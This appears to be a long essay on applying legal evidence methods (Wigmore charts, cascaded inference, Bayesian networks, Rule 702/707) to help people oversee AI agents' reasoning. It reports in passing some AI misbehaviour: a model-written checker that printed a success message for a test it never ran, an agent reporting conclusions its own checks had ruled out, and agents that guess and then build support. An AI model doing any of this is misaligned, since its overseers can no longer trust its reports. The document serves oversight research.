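The blood is a pure link in the top row and a strand that the case can do without in the bottom row. As the other evidence gets stronger, the required probability for the blood falls slowly at first, and it is still 0.94 when the other evidence makes guilt as likely as not. So when the standard for the conclusion is high, it is usually safer to treat a mixed fact as a link, unless the rest of the case is nearly strong enough without it.

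Estimating *b* takes some care. Tillers argues that one line of evidence can make people reconsider another, and a mistake can do the same. If the blood was never there, a laboratory made an error, so the jury should not only disregard the blood but also trust that laboratory's other results less.

A strand also has links of its own. The line of reasoning from the blood test to guilt fails if the test was wrong, so the test's accuracy is a link in that line. Whether a step is a link or a strand therefore depends on the conclusion in question.

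### Experts whose reasoning a judge cannot repeat

When an expert witness presents a conclusion that a judge could not have reached alone, the judge is in much the same position as someone overseeing an AI system. In American federal courts, the judge decides whether the expert's reasoning is reliable enough for a jury to hear.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, industrial chemicals he had been exposed to at work. His experts relied on studies of infant mice that developed tumours after being injected with PCBs, and on four studies of people exposed to chemicals. The mice had received far larger doses than he had and developed a different kind of cancer, and none of the human studies clearly linked PCBs to lung cancer. The trial judge excluded the testimony. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion, holding that a judge may find that the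 "analytical gap" between an expert's data and conclusion is too great.

The trial judge had assessed the studies one at a time. The experts said their conclusion rested on all the studies together, and Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, thought this could be a proper scientific method. In the terms of *Shepherd*, the experts offered the studies as strands, and the judge tested each as though it had to support the conclusion alone. That was a mistake in principle, but it may have made little difference to the result. If a study would probably have come out the same way whether or not PCBs cause lung cancer, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and four such studies barely change the odds.

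The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Philadelphia, had applied a stricter-sounding rule to each step in the *Paoli Railroad Yard* litigation (1994), which also concerned PCBs. Any step that makes an expert's analysis unreliable makes the testimony inadmissible, whether the expert chose a bad method or misapplied a good one. The rule covers only steps that make the analysis as a whole unreliable, so testimony should still be admissible despite a doubtful step that the conclusion does not need. The court also said that the party offering the expert has to show that the opinion is reliable, but not that it is correct.

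Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party offering expert testimony must show the judge that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule's text. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury as questions of weight, when the judge should have decided them. The conjunction problem also arises here, because a judge could read the rule as applying the standard to each requirement or to all four together.

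### The proposed rule for AI evidence

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the system but does not know how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Furman chairs, published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. The original text, which appears in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, would have applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. They also disagreed about whether a jury should ever hear such evidence without a supporting expert.

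In May 2026 the committee put off further action and revised the draft. The new version covers only AI and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, although a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. According to a note attached to the draft, judges should usually find that a system whose results nobody can explain has not met the standard, but an expert could overcome this by explaining how the system was trained and showing, for instance through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The note also suggests asking whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether its records allow someone to reproduce or audit the output.

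Validation studies can support a conclusion even when nobody can follow the reasoning behind it. However, few investigating agents are accurate enough for their conclusions to be accepted on their record alone. Meta's Diviner is certainly not, since it found the exact cause in 45% of scored investigations.

Rule 707 is not in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date it could take effect more than three years away. The committee returned to AI evidence at a meeting in Boston in October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

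Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has proposed extending the hearsay rule instead. This rule generally stops witnesses from testifying about what another person told them. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Bellin warns that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Furman's committee considered the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. An overseer can question a model, but the answers are more output from the same system.

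### Sorting the five steps

In the argument about the damaged customer records, steps 2 and 3 are links, because if either is false, the update is almost certainly not the cause.

Step 1, that the log times are right, is a link only because the agent has no other evidence about the order of events. Suppose the update program saved a copy of the table before it started. If the records in that copy are intact, the damage happened after the copy was made, whether or not the log times are right. The log times would then be one of two strands supporting step 2.

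Step 4, that nothing else wrote to the table, is partly a link and partly a strand. If it is false, the agent can no longer identify the update as the cause by elimination, but the update could still be the cause, with a probability of about one third on the rough guesses used earlier. Step 5 is the conclusion, so the standard for the conclusion applies to it.

The legal rules would treat this argument very differently:

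| Rule | What it would mean for the damaged records |
|---|---|
| Flat ban on inference upon inference | The conclusion fails because it rests on facts that the agent only inferred |
| Florida's version | Step 4 fails because a script run by hand is a reasonable alternative |
| *Masonite* | The agent must test the update directly if it reasonably can |
| Standard applied only to the conclusion | At about 0.63, the conclusion passes if "more likely than not" is enough |
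| *Shepherd*, with a standard of 0.95 | Steps 2 and 3 fall short at about 0.9 each |
| *Paoli* and Rule 702 | The agent must show that its methods were reliable, for instance that the search in step 4 covered the right table and period |
| Revised draft of Rule 707 | Someone must explain how the agent reliably reaches such conclusions, or show that it rarely errs in similar cases |

An overseer who wanted a probability of 0.95 could not reach it by checking the first four steps, because even if all four were certain, the conclusion's probability would be only 0.9. The remaining doubt is about causes such as a failing disk. The agent could address that doubt with the direct test that *Masonite* calls for, by running the update on an intact copy of the records on a different machine. If the same damage appeared, the overseer would have strong evidence that the update caused the original damage,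 and that evidence would not depend on the server's clock, the original disk or the search for other programs.

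## Drawing the argument: Wigmore charts for AI reasoning

To sort an argument into links and strands, an overseer has to know which claims support which. This is easy to keep in mind for an argument of five steps but very hard for one of fifty. In 1913 Wigmore published a method for drawing these connections. Lawyers already had many rules about which evidence a jury could hear, but no method for working out what that evidence proved. Wigmore wanted to help lawyers "rationally determine the net persuasive effect" of a large and varied body of evidence (quoted in Leclerc, Verges and Vial, 2022).

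### Key lists, shapes and lines

Wigmore's method produces a key list and a chart. The key list gives a number to every claim in the argument, from the smallest piece of evidence to the final conclusion. The chart represents each numbered claim by a shape and joins the shapes with lines. Goodwin (2000), in *Wigmore's Chart Method*, describes the main symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Square | Something a witness said under oath |
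| Circle | Any other fact, such as a circumstance or an inferred claim |
| Upward arrow | The lower claim supports the higher one |
| Triangle on the left | An explanation that would weaken the inference |
| Triangle on the right | A reply that rebuts the explanation |
| Dot inside a shape | The person drawing the chart believes the claim |
| Small open circle inside a shape | That person disbelieves it |
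| Question mark inside a shape | That person is in doubt |

Extra marks on the lines record whether an inference seems strong or weak.

Wigmore used these symbols to chart a 1901 murder case. The prosecution wanted to prove that the accused, Umilian, had felt vengeful towards the victim, Jedrusik. Jedrusik had written to a priest, falsely alleging that Umilian already had a family in the old country, and the priest had at first refused to marry Umilian. On the chart, these facts are below the claim about revenge and point up to it. An explanation on the left weakens the inference, because Umilian's anger should have passed once the wedding finally took place. The two replies on the right are that the men still saw each other every day and that Umilian's wife stayed there too, which probably kept them jealous.

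The marks for belief record only what the person drawing the chart thinks. Wigmore knew of no laws of logic that could settle what anyone should think about a mixed body of evidence. He believed people would still reason better if they could see every belief they were relying on.

Goodwin considers the triangles the most valuable part of the method and illustrates them with an example from the Roman teacher Quintilian. A man has blood on his cloak, and an accuser infers that he took part in a stabbing. But the blood could have come from a chicken he sacrificed or a nosebleed. The accuser responds by calling a neighbour, who testifies that the man never sacrifices, and a doctor, who found nothing wrong with his nose. The inference gets stronger with each innocent explanation the accuser rules out.

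### The generalisation behind each inference

Every inference relies on some generalisation about how things usually happen. Wigmore almost always left these off his charts because he thought that stating one only moves the argument to whether it is true. Goodwin has some sympathy for this. The generalisation behind the bloody cloak inference would be that people with blood on their cloaks have probably been involved in stabbings. Few people have the experience to judge that, and it is probably false.

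In the modern version of the method, the analyst writes out the generalisations. This version comes mainly from *Analysis of Evidence*, a textbook by Terence Anderson, David Schum and William Twining. In *The Logic of Forensic Proof*, a guide for British courts and forensic scientists, Roberts and Aitken argue that generalisations tend to seem obvious until someone puts them into words.

In *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the trial of Edith Thompson, whose lover stabbed her husband to death, to illustrate how generalisations affect verdicts. The evidence included Thompson's admission that she wrote to her lover and went out with him without her husband's consent. One generalisation that could connect this admission to the claim that she incited the murder is that "older women tend to dominate". A juror might rely on that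 generalisation without noticing it, but would find it much harder to defend aloud.

Anderson, Schum and Twining divide the work into seven steps:

1. Decide who is doing the analysis, for what purpose and at what stage.
2. State the final claim exactly.
3. Break it into the claims that it requires.
4. Choose the main theories of what happened.
5. Record the evidence that bears on them.
6. Draw the chart and write the key list.
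7. Check and revise both.

The second step needs care because "the update caused the damage" and "the company should withdraw the update" are different claims, and a chart for one would omit evidence that matters to the other.

Roberts and Aitken reduce Wigmore's symbols to about ten. They drop all 22 of his marks for strength and add G for a generalisation and A for an assumption. Each line of argument has to end at the bottom of the chart in evidence that the decision-maker can examine, a fact that nobody needs to prove, a generalisation or an assumption. Otherwise, the inference is "free-floating". They suggest that 20 or 30 claims are enough to make useful progress, while a fairly thorough analysis of a decided case may need 250 to 300.

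### Charting the damaged records

The key list for the damaged customer records can keep the numbers of the agent's five steps and add the evidence, generalisations and rival explanations around them:

| No. | Claim | Type | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The log times are right | Assumption | Supports 2 and 4 |
| 2 | The update ran before the damage began | Inference | Supports 5 |
| 3 | The update wrote to the damaged table | Inference | Supports 5 |
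| 4 | Nothing else wrote there in that period | Inference | Supports 5 |
| 5 | The update caused the damage | Conclusion | |
| 6 | The log puts the update before the first damaged record | Evidence | Supports 2 |
| 7 | The update's code has a command that can write to the table | Evidence | Supports 3 |
| 8 | A search of the log for other writes found nothing | Evidence | Supports 4 |
| 9 | Every write to the table leaves an entry in the log | Generalisation | Connects 8 to 4 |
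| 10 | An employee ran a script that the log did not record | Explanation | Weakens the inference from 8 to 4 |
| 11 | Records change only when a program writes to them | Generalisation | Connects 2, 3 and 4 to 5 |
| 12 | A failing disk corrupted the table | Explanation | Weakens the inference to 5 |

On the chart, claim 5 is at the top, with 2, 3 and 4 below it and the evidence at the bottom. Claims 10 and 12 are on the left, and nothing is on the right to answer them.

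The important addition is claim 9, which the agent never stated. If the log does not record changes that people make by hand, the search would have found nothing whether or not an employee had run a script. Its likelihood ratio on that question would be 1, so it would give no reason to rule the script out. Claim 9 is easy to test by making a harmless change to the table by hand and repeating the agent's search.

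Claim 1 now has a second role that the five-step list did not show. The agent used the log times to choose which period to search. If the clock was an hour out, the agent may have searched the wrong hour as well as putting the events in the wrong order.

Wigmore's distinction between squares and circles also helps here. If the overseer can open the search and its output in the trajectory, claim 8 is like an exhibit that a jury can examine. It is more like testimony if the overseer has only the agent's statement that it searched and found nothing, and someone may then need to check whether the agent is reliable.

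### Charts that models draw

A model can chart a long document in minutes, and researchers have begun to measure how well it does so. Shen and colleagues built a benchmark from 453 Chinese court cases. For each case, a model had to identify the facts the court needed to establish, link the evidence to those facts, and write out the generalisations, called "experiences" in the benchmark. The best system, an agent with a set of legal tools, scored 31.5 out of 100 overall, and GPT-4o scored 25.7. Linking was the weakest part. The agent found about 41% of the correct links, but only about 10% of the links it drew were correct, because models tended to connect evidence to a fact whether or not the evidence supported it.

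These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. Much of the scoring also measured shared wording, so a good generalisation in different words could score badly. Even so, an unnecessary link is a serious fault in a chart, because it makes a claim look better supported than it is.

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that gives the user control over the links in an argument. A model extracts claims, evidence and generalisations from a set of documents, and the user edits the resulting graph. The model can propose additions, but they enter the user's argument only if the user accepts them.

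In one demonstration, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds 16 items in favour and 4 against. But 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice, and in the one clinical trial, 27.7% of patients responded to the drug combined with an existing therapy, compared with 36.0% on the existing therapy alone. The favourable case depends on the generalisation that what works in mice will work in patients, which none of the papers stated and the system marked as inferred. This is the same kind of discovery as claim 9. However, Vink and colleagues designed the scenario and did not compare the system with ordinary reading or an ordinary chatbot.

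Drawing a chart might also change the model's answer. In *Glassbox* (November 2026), Nowak, Bickov and colleagues tested this with a chat system that draws an argument map beside each answer. They gave two models three sets of test questions and compared four kinds of map with ordinary chain of thought. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 3.0 percentage points to a loss of 5.1, depending on the model, the questions and the kind of map, with no consistent pattern. Overall, the maps did little harm to accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the maps represented the arguments correctly.

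### Checking a chart that a model drew

Ordinary software can easily find some faults in a chart. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher had Claude chart 164 pages of briefs from a US Supreme Court case about whether a woman could sue a hotel she never meant to visit. The chart had 40 arguments joined by 92 lines, 52 showing attacks and 40 showing support. Claude also wrote a short program, which confirmed that every line joined arguments that existed. According to Claude, only an expert could judge whether the chart was legally accurate.

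The program also needed checking. It reported that the arguments were in a chronologically possible order, but the code in the paper never tests this and would print the same message for any chart. An overseer who saw only the list of successful checks would have wrongly believed that the program had tested the order.

Either another model or a simple program can check a chart for structural faults. Bąba and Chudziak compared the two in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (October 2026). They planted one fault at a time in 112 human-annotated argument graphs, then gave the graphs to Gemini 3.7 Flash and to a simple program. The faults included missing fields, references to nonexistent claims, and circular support, where a claim helps to support itself. The program catches all such faults by design, and the model caught nearly all of them, including 97% of the circular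 arguments.

The difference appeared on graphs without faults. The model reported faults in 11 of the 112, or 9.8%, and on 6.2% it gave different verdicts when it was run again on the same graph. Some of its mistakes came from reading a claim that blocked an argument as one that supported it. It also took nearly three seconds per graph, while the program took about a thousandth of a second. Bąba and Chudziak recommend using software to find every fault that a fixed rule can detect, then using models, and finally people, for the rest.

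That seems right, but the rest include the hardest faults. A chart of the damaged records could pass every structural check even if claim 9 were false. The graphs in the study were also small, with three to ten claims each, and other researchers have found that models check graphs less reliably as the graphs grow.

### Fixing the acceptable routes in advance

An agent that draws its chart after reaching a conclusion can choose whatever structure makes the conclusion look good. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, October 2026) prevents this by fixing the acceptable structures before the agent sees any evidence. The system is designed for agents that check records against an organisation's requirements.

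Suppose a company investigates a report of a software flaw only if the report has a description. The report must also have either a severity rating and a curator-reviewed advisory, or a reference to a published advisory. Khosravi and Huo call each sufficient combination an evidence route. The items in a route are links, and the routes are strands. A program separate from the agent records the result of every check and rejects any conclusion that has no complete route. If the curator's review is missing, the program does not accept the report and directs the agent to the published advisory instead.

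Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 tasks built from public records of software flaws, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. One agent, running on the model Qwen2.5-32B, could see the requirements, the routes and the results of its own checks, but nothing forced it to follow them. On 26.7% of the tasks, it reported conclusions that the records did not justify. In 67 cases, its own checks had ruled out every route to the conclusion it reported. With PRIME, the same model reported no unjustified conclusions.

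An agent without any of this information reached unjustified conclusions on fewer tasks (13.0%) than the informed agent, partly because it often reached no conclusion at all. When some conclusion was justified, it reported one 59% of the time, compared with 99% for the informed agent.

PRIME's zero follows from the test's design, because the rules it enforced were also the scoring standard and its checks were exact. On a scale that gave up to 100 points for justified conclusions, the informed agent scored 38.0. PRIME scored lower, at 30.1, when it only refused conclusions, because the agent tended to stop early. It scored 45.5 when it also suggested what to check next, and 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks, when it ran the remaining checks itself.

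Two further experiments are more informative about real use. In one, the model had to judge passages of text, so its checks could be wrong. PRIME reported unjustified conclusions on 4.6% of 240 tasks, or 0.8% when it required a second judgement that agreed with the first. In the other, a model drafted rules from a US regulation on reporting the results of clinical trials. When a script applied these rules to 1,999 registered trials, 70 of its conclusions went further than an independent tracker supported. The drafted rules had left out certificates that can extend a deadline, and 55 of the 70 conclusions involved these certificates.

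Before the investigation began, the overseer of the damaged records could set two conditions, either of which would allow the agent to blame the update. The first is that the agent has confirmed claims 1 to 4 and claim 9 and has tested the disk. The second is that the update has damaged an intact copy of the records in the same way. This would stop the agent from presenting a guess as a finding. But investigations often turn up unexpected evidence, and a fixed list would reject some good arguments. PRIME is therefore better suited to routine reviews than to open questions about what went wrong.

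### What charts cost and whether they help

Charts can take a long time to draw. Goodwin mentions a student's chart that was 37 feet long and another with 613 claims. Wigmore offered no rule for when to stop. Roberts and Aitken reply that a lawyer doesn't have to chart a whole case and can concentrate on the arguments in dispute. For the damaged records, an overseer with ten minutes could chart just step 4, which has the lowest probability.

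Different people also draw different charts from the same evidence. Roberts and Aitken accept this and repeat Tillers and Schum's remark that a chart maps its maker's mind rather than the world. The differences can be useful. If two engineers chart the same trajectory separately and only one includes claim 9, they have found something to check.

Charts also handle rival theories that explain everything at once poorly. In Goodwin's experience, they work well for comparing "X did it" with "X did not do it", but badly for "Y did it and framed X", because the same explanation has to appear beside almost every piece of evidence. The failing disk could pose the same problem, since it might have damaged the log as well as the customer table, which would cast doubt on claims 6 and 8 along with the conclusion.

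Charts that models draw have a problem that Wigmore did not face. A model can produce a neat, connected chart for an agent that guessed the answer and looked for support afterwards. In the exchange-rate case that Kwok and colleagues describe, a chart could make the agent that guessed look as careful as the one that traced the error. An overseer can guard against this to some extent by requiring each piece of evidence to point to the place in the trajectory where the agent found it. (Whether the written reasoning is what led the model to its answer is a further question.)

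There is little evidence on whether charts help people judge arguments. Nowak and colleagues cite research by Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart that found benefits for comprehension, and a meta-analysis by Lin and colleagues that found them for critical thinking, but both concern students. Roberts and Aitken know of no systematic data on how practising lawyers use Wigmore's method, although Twining estimates that at least 1,500 people have completed university courses in it. Vink and colleagues interviewed four professionals during guided demonstrations. All four recognised the structure from their own work, but one, a consultant, worried about handing over the process, because sorting through documents was also how the consultant came to understand them. None of these researchers measured whether overseers catch more faulty AI arguments with a chart than without one, though Nowak and colleagues plan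 to test whether their maps help people find planted errors.

Finally, a chart shows an argument's structure but not its strength. The lawyer Vink and colleagues interviewed said that a Supreme Court decision outweighs rulings from lower courts, but a chart would show each as one more item of support. Some tools do attach numbers. In a Glassbox demonstration, a user raised the confidence in one claim from 0.6 to 0.9, and the figure for the conclusion rose from 40% to 52%. The accuracy of that figure depends on the rule the software used to combine the numbers.

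## How doubt passes along a chain: cascaded inference and Bayesian networks

A chart shows which claims support which, but we need a further rule to work out how doubt about the evidence affects the conclusion. David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, derived such rules from probability theory. He studied cascaded inference, in which an uncertain conclusion serves as evidence for the next one. Wigmore had noticed that most reasoning in court takes this form, but he had no mathematics for it.

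### What a report is worth

Suppose a log entry appears with probability 0.8 if an update caused some damage and 0.1 if it did not. An overseer who sees the entry has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, but often the overseer sees only an agent's report that the entry exists. Suppose the agent reports the entry 90% of the time when it is there (its hit rate) and 10% of the time when it is not (its false-alarm rate).

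Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, warn against confusing an event with a report of it. The agent may be correctly reporting a real entry or mistakenly reporting one that does not exist, so the probability of the report has two parts:

- If the update is to blame: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- If it is not: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The report's likelihood ratio is 0.74/0.18, or about 4.1. That is just over half the likelihood ratio of the evidence itself, even though the agent is right nine times in ten.

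Schum (1999), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, gives the general formula. Let *a* be the probability of the fact if the claim is true and *b* its probability if the claim is false. Let *h* be the source's hit rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. Then:

likelihood ratio of the report = (a(h − f) + f) / (b(h − f) + f)

This version assumes that the source's accuracy depends only on whether the fact is there.

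If the agent reports to a second agent, which reports to the overseer, the same calculation applies, with 0.74 and 0.18 in place of 0.8 and 0.1. The following table continues the chain with equally reliable sources. The last column assumes a 0.2 probability that the update was to blame before anyone looked at the log.

| Sources between the entry and the overseer | Probability of the report if the update is to blame | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the update is to blame |
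|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.2 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.2 | 0.23 |

The ratio tends to 1 because each source multiplies the gap between the two probabilities by *h* − *f*, which is 0.8 here. After enough sources, the overseer would be about equally likely to receive the report whether or not the update was to blame, so the report would be almost no evidence either way.

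Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a different result. The probability that all ten sources reported correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, and for 100 sources it is about 0.00003. But the probability that the update is to blame never drops below the 0.2 it started from. How far the chain should move the overseer's opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, not on this product. A long chain of unreliable reports is no reason to think the update is not to blame. Steps 2 and 3 of the damaged-records argument are different, because if they were false, the update would not be to blame.

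### Which weaknesses matter most

False alarms do more harm here than misses. If the single agent in the example never missed an entry but raised false alarms 10% of the time, the ratio would rise only from 4.1 to 4.3. If it raised no false alarms but missed one entry in ten, the ratio would return to 8. An overseer who knows only that an agent is "90% accurate" doesn't know its false-alarm rate, which matters most.

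The value of a report also depends on how rare the reported fact is. Schum and Martin point out that a fact with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10 under two competing hypotheses has the same likelihood ratio, 4, as a fact with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, yet reports of the two facts differ in value. With the same 90% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate, a report of the more common fact has a ratio of about 2.3 and a report of the rarer one has a ratio of about 1.2, because false alarms make up more of the reports when a fact is rare.

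Schum and Martin found that the position of a weak link makes no difference, provided that each event depends directly only on the next one up. This counts against Cohen's view that the first inference in a chain needs the strictest proof. They also found that a chain can fail to support its conclusion even if each step supports the next. For example, a monitoring tool might usually report unusual writes to a table correctly, but also report them falsely when a disk is failing. A report would make it more likely that the update wrote to the table, and a write would make it more likely that the update was to blame. Yet the report could still count against blaming the update if the tool produced it mostly when the disk was at fault.

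Several sources that each look at the log for themselves are worth much more than a chain of the same sources. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, derived ratios for combinations of agreeing and conflicting reports. If two agents with the rates above independently report the entry, the ratio is about 7.2, compared with 2.8 when one agent repeats what the other said. If they disagree, their reports cancel out and the ratio is 1. More agents could bring the ratio closer to 8 but never above it, because reports of an entry cannot reveal more than the entry itself. Multiplying 4.1 by 4.1 to get about 17 would count the same entry twice. (Agents that share a source of error add less than these figures suggest.)

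### How people judge cascaded evidence

People often skip the calculation, pick the most likely answer at one stage and reason from it at the next as though it were certain. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) named this tendency in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*. In the log example, an overseer who did this after one agent's report would use a ratio of 8 instead of 4.1 and put the probability that the update was to blame at 0.67 instead of 0.51.

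Schum and Martin tested how consistently people judge this kind of evidence. Twenty undergraduates who had never taken a college course in probability spent five and a half weeks on 12 invented criminal cases, each with four to six main pieces of testimony. They judged every case in three ways:

- They gave one likelihood ratio for the whole case.
- They gave a ratio for each piece of testimony, and the researchers multiplied these.
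- They estimated the probabilities behind each ratio, such as how likely a witness was to report an event that had not happened, and the researchers did the rest.

The three methods should agree under the rules of probability, but they often disagreed, even about which side the evidence favoured. The first two methods favoured the same side in 55% of comparisons, and the last two did so in 76%. When the evidence favoured guilt, the median ratio was 2 for judgements of the whole case, 5 for judgements of each piece of testimony, and 10 for the detailed estimates.

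So people can gain too much confidence from one uncertain chain, as Gettys and colleagues found, and too little from many pieces of evidence together. Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, describe the second tendency as well established and say that people judge individual pieces of evidence well but combine them badly. Schum and Martin also allow for a simpler explanation, that their participants disliked using large numbers.

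Participants missed some important details when they judged whole pieces of testimony. When a second witness contradicted the first, participants gave the second witness's testimony no weight or counted it as agreement in 57 of 120 judgements, although their own detailed estimates implied that it should count against the first. When two witnesses said the same thing, participants gave the second nearly as much weight as the first, but their detailed estimates gave the second much less.

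Participants recognised that testimony weakens with each step between it and the verdict. But the experiment measured only whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another. The cases were invented and had no true verdicts, so the experiment could not show that the detailed estimates were more accurate.

Johnson and Halpin's experiment for the US Army did have a right answer. In a pilot and a main study, more than 20 intelligence officers read 50 messages about an opposing force near a border and estimated whether it would attack, defend or withdraw. Some directly judged what each message implied about the three outcomes. Others used a staged method, in which they judged only what each message implied about how the force was positioned, and a computer worked out what that implied for the outcomes. Officers who used the staged method did better, as did those who saw the computer's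 running estimates. But the researchers had supplied the probabilities linking the stages, so the officers may have benefited from the researchers' knowledge as well as from the method.

### A network for the damaged records

A Bayesian network extends these calculations to arguments that branch. A claim's parents are the claims with arrows pointing directly to it, and each claim has a table that gives its probability for every combination of true and false parents. The arrows may not form a loop.

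A network for the damaged customer records can use the figures from the agent's five steps. Those figures already take account of what the agent found in the log. The additional figures, for what happens if a step is false, are rough guesses.

| Claim | Parents | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| The clock was right | None | 0.95 |
| The update ran before the damage began | Clock | 0.9 if the clock was right, 0.5 if it was wrong |
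| The update wrote to the table | None | 0.9 |
| Nothing else wrote to the table | Clock | 0.8 if the clock was right, 0.6 if it was wrong |
| The update caused the damage | Order of events, the update's write, other writes | 0.9 if all three parents are true, 0.33 if only "nothing else wrote" is false, 0 otherwise |

The clock has two arrows leading out of it because the agent used the log times both to order the events and to choose which hour to search. To find the probability that the update caused the damage, first suppose that the clock was right:

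0.9 × 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.33) ≈ 0.64

The same calculation for a wrong clock gives:

0.5 × 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.33) ≈ 0.30

Weighting these by the probabilities that the clock is right or wrong gives 0.95 × 0.64 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.62. This is close to the earlier estimate of 0.63, which came from sorting the possibilities by the first step to fail.

The network is more useful for working out what a new fact would change. Suppose the overseer can also run the update on an intact copy of the records. This adds a sixth claim, that the copy suffers the same damage, with "the update caused the damage" as its parent. Its probability might be 0.9 if the update caused the original damage and 0.02 if it did not.

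| What the overseer learns | Probability that the update caused the damage |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.62 |
| The clock was right | 0.64 |
| The clock was wrong | 0.30 |
| Nothing else wrote to the table | 0.72 |
| Something else wrote to the table | 0.26 |
| The update damages the copy | 0.99 |
| The update leaves the copy unharmed | 0.14 |

Confirming that the clock was right would hardly change the overseer's opinion, while the test on a copy could nearly settle the question. Information also passes against the arrows. If the test leaves the copy intact, the probability that nothing else wrote to the table falls from 0.79 to 0.64, so the overseer has more reason to look for a script that someone ran by hand.

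The missing arrows in the diagram represent an assumption that once a claim's parents are known, earlier claims make no further difference to it. Six true-or-false claims have 64 possible combinations, but with this assumption the network needs only 16 numbers. Software does the arithmetic for larger networks. Some methods of checking AI reasoning pass doubt between steps in a similar way.

### The case of Sacco and Vanzetti

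Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane applied these methods to the disputed 1921 trial of Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists who were convicted of murdering a payroll guard in Massachusetts and executed in 1927. Kadane and Schum charted 395 items of evidence, 226 from the trial and 169 that emerged later. Of the 395 items, 164 bore directly on the points that the prosecution had to prove. The other 231 were ancillary evidence, which bears on how far to trust other evidence.

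A factory worker named Peiser, for example, said he heard shots, looked out a window, and saw Sacco at the scene. But a colleague said Peiser had dived under a workbench when the shooting started. The colleague's testimony affects Peiser's hit and false-alarm rates, though it isn't directly about Sacco. If Peiser could see nothing, he would have been equally likely to name Sacco whether or not Sacco was there, and his testimony would have a ratio of 1.

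Another witness, Wade, said only that he saw a man who looked like Sacco. The less credible Peiser is, the more this testimony adds. If Peiser was certainly right, a man who looked like Sacco was certainly there, and Wade's testimony adds nothing.

Kadane and Schum used software for the more complicated parts of the case, such as the bullet that killed the guard. The prosecution said the bullet came from the pistol Sacco was carrying when the police arrested him. A match would not prove much by itself, because someone else could have fired the pistol during the robbery. Evidence that Sacco fired it during the robbery would make the match much more important, and the network let Kadane and Schum calculate the combined effect of the two.

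No statistics exist for events like these, so Schum says the ancillary evidence has to justify the probabilities. He and Kadane calculated what followed from several sets of beliefs about the witnesses, so a reader who doubts their view of Peiser can see how much that doubt changes the result.

### Reusable patterns

Building a network from scratch for each case is slow, and Fenton, Neil and Lagnado have proposed a set of small patterns, called idioms, that analysts can combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several. The simplest has one arrow from a hypothesis to a piece of evidence. The evidence accuracy idiom adds a second arrow, from a claim about the evidence's accuracy to the evidence. For instance, the result of a driver's alcohol test depends on how much the driver drank and on whether the test worked and the police officer reported the result honestly. Another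 idiom represents items of evidence that depend on each other.

The accuracy idiom fits most of what an agent reports. The time in a log entry depends on when the event happened and whether the clock was right. An empty search result depends on whether anything was there and whether the search covered the right period. If an overseer's template had a place for accuracy beside every piece of evidence, someone would have to fill it in, and that person would be less likely to treat the agent's best guess as a fact.

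### Where the numbers come from

Bayesian networks that model whole court cases remain controversial. According to Mackor, the Netherlands appears to be the only country whose courts have ruled on their use. Meester (2019) responds to a network for the Dutch murder case known as Simonshaven in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, arguing that analysing a full case this way is not feasible and that assigning numbers to the probabilities is a serious problem.

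The statisticians Bozza, Taroni and Aitken defend subjective probabilities in Quaestio Facti (2026). They argue that a probability describes what someone knows, so it does not require statistics about similar events. A judge who is unsure what number to give can imagine an urn of 100 balls and ask how many would have to be red for drawing a red one to seem as likely as the claim. Once the judge states the number, the parties can challenge it, and anyone can change it to see whether the result changes.

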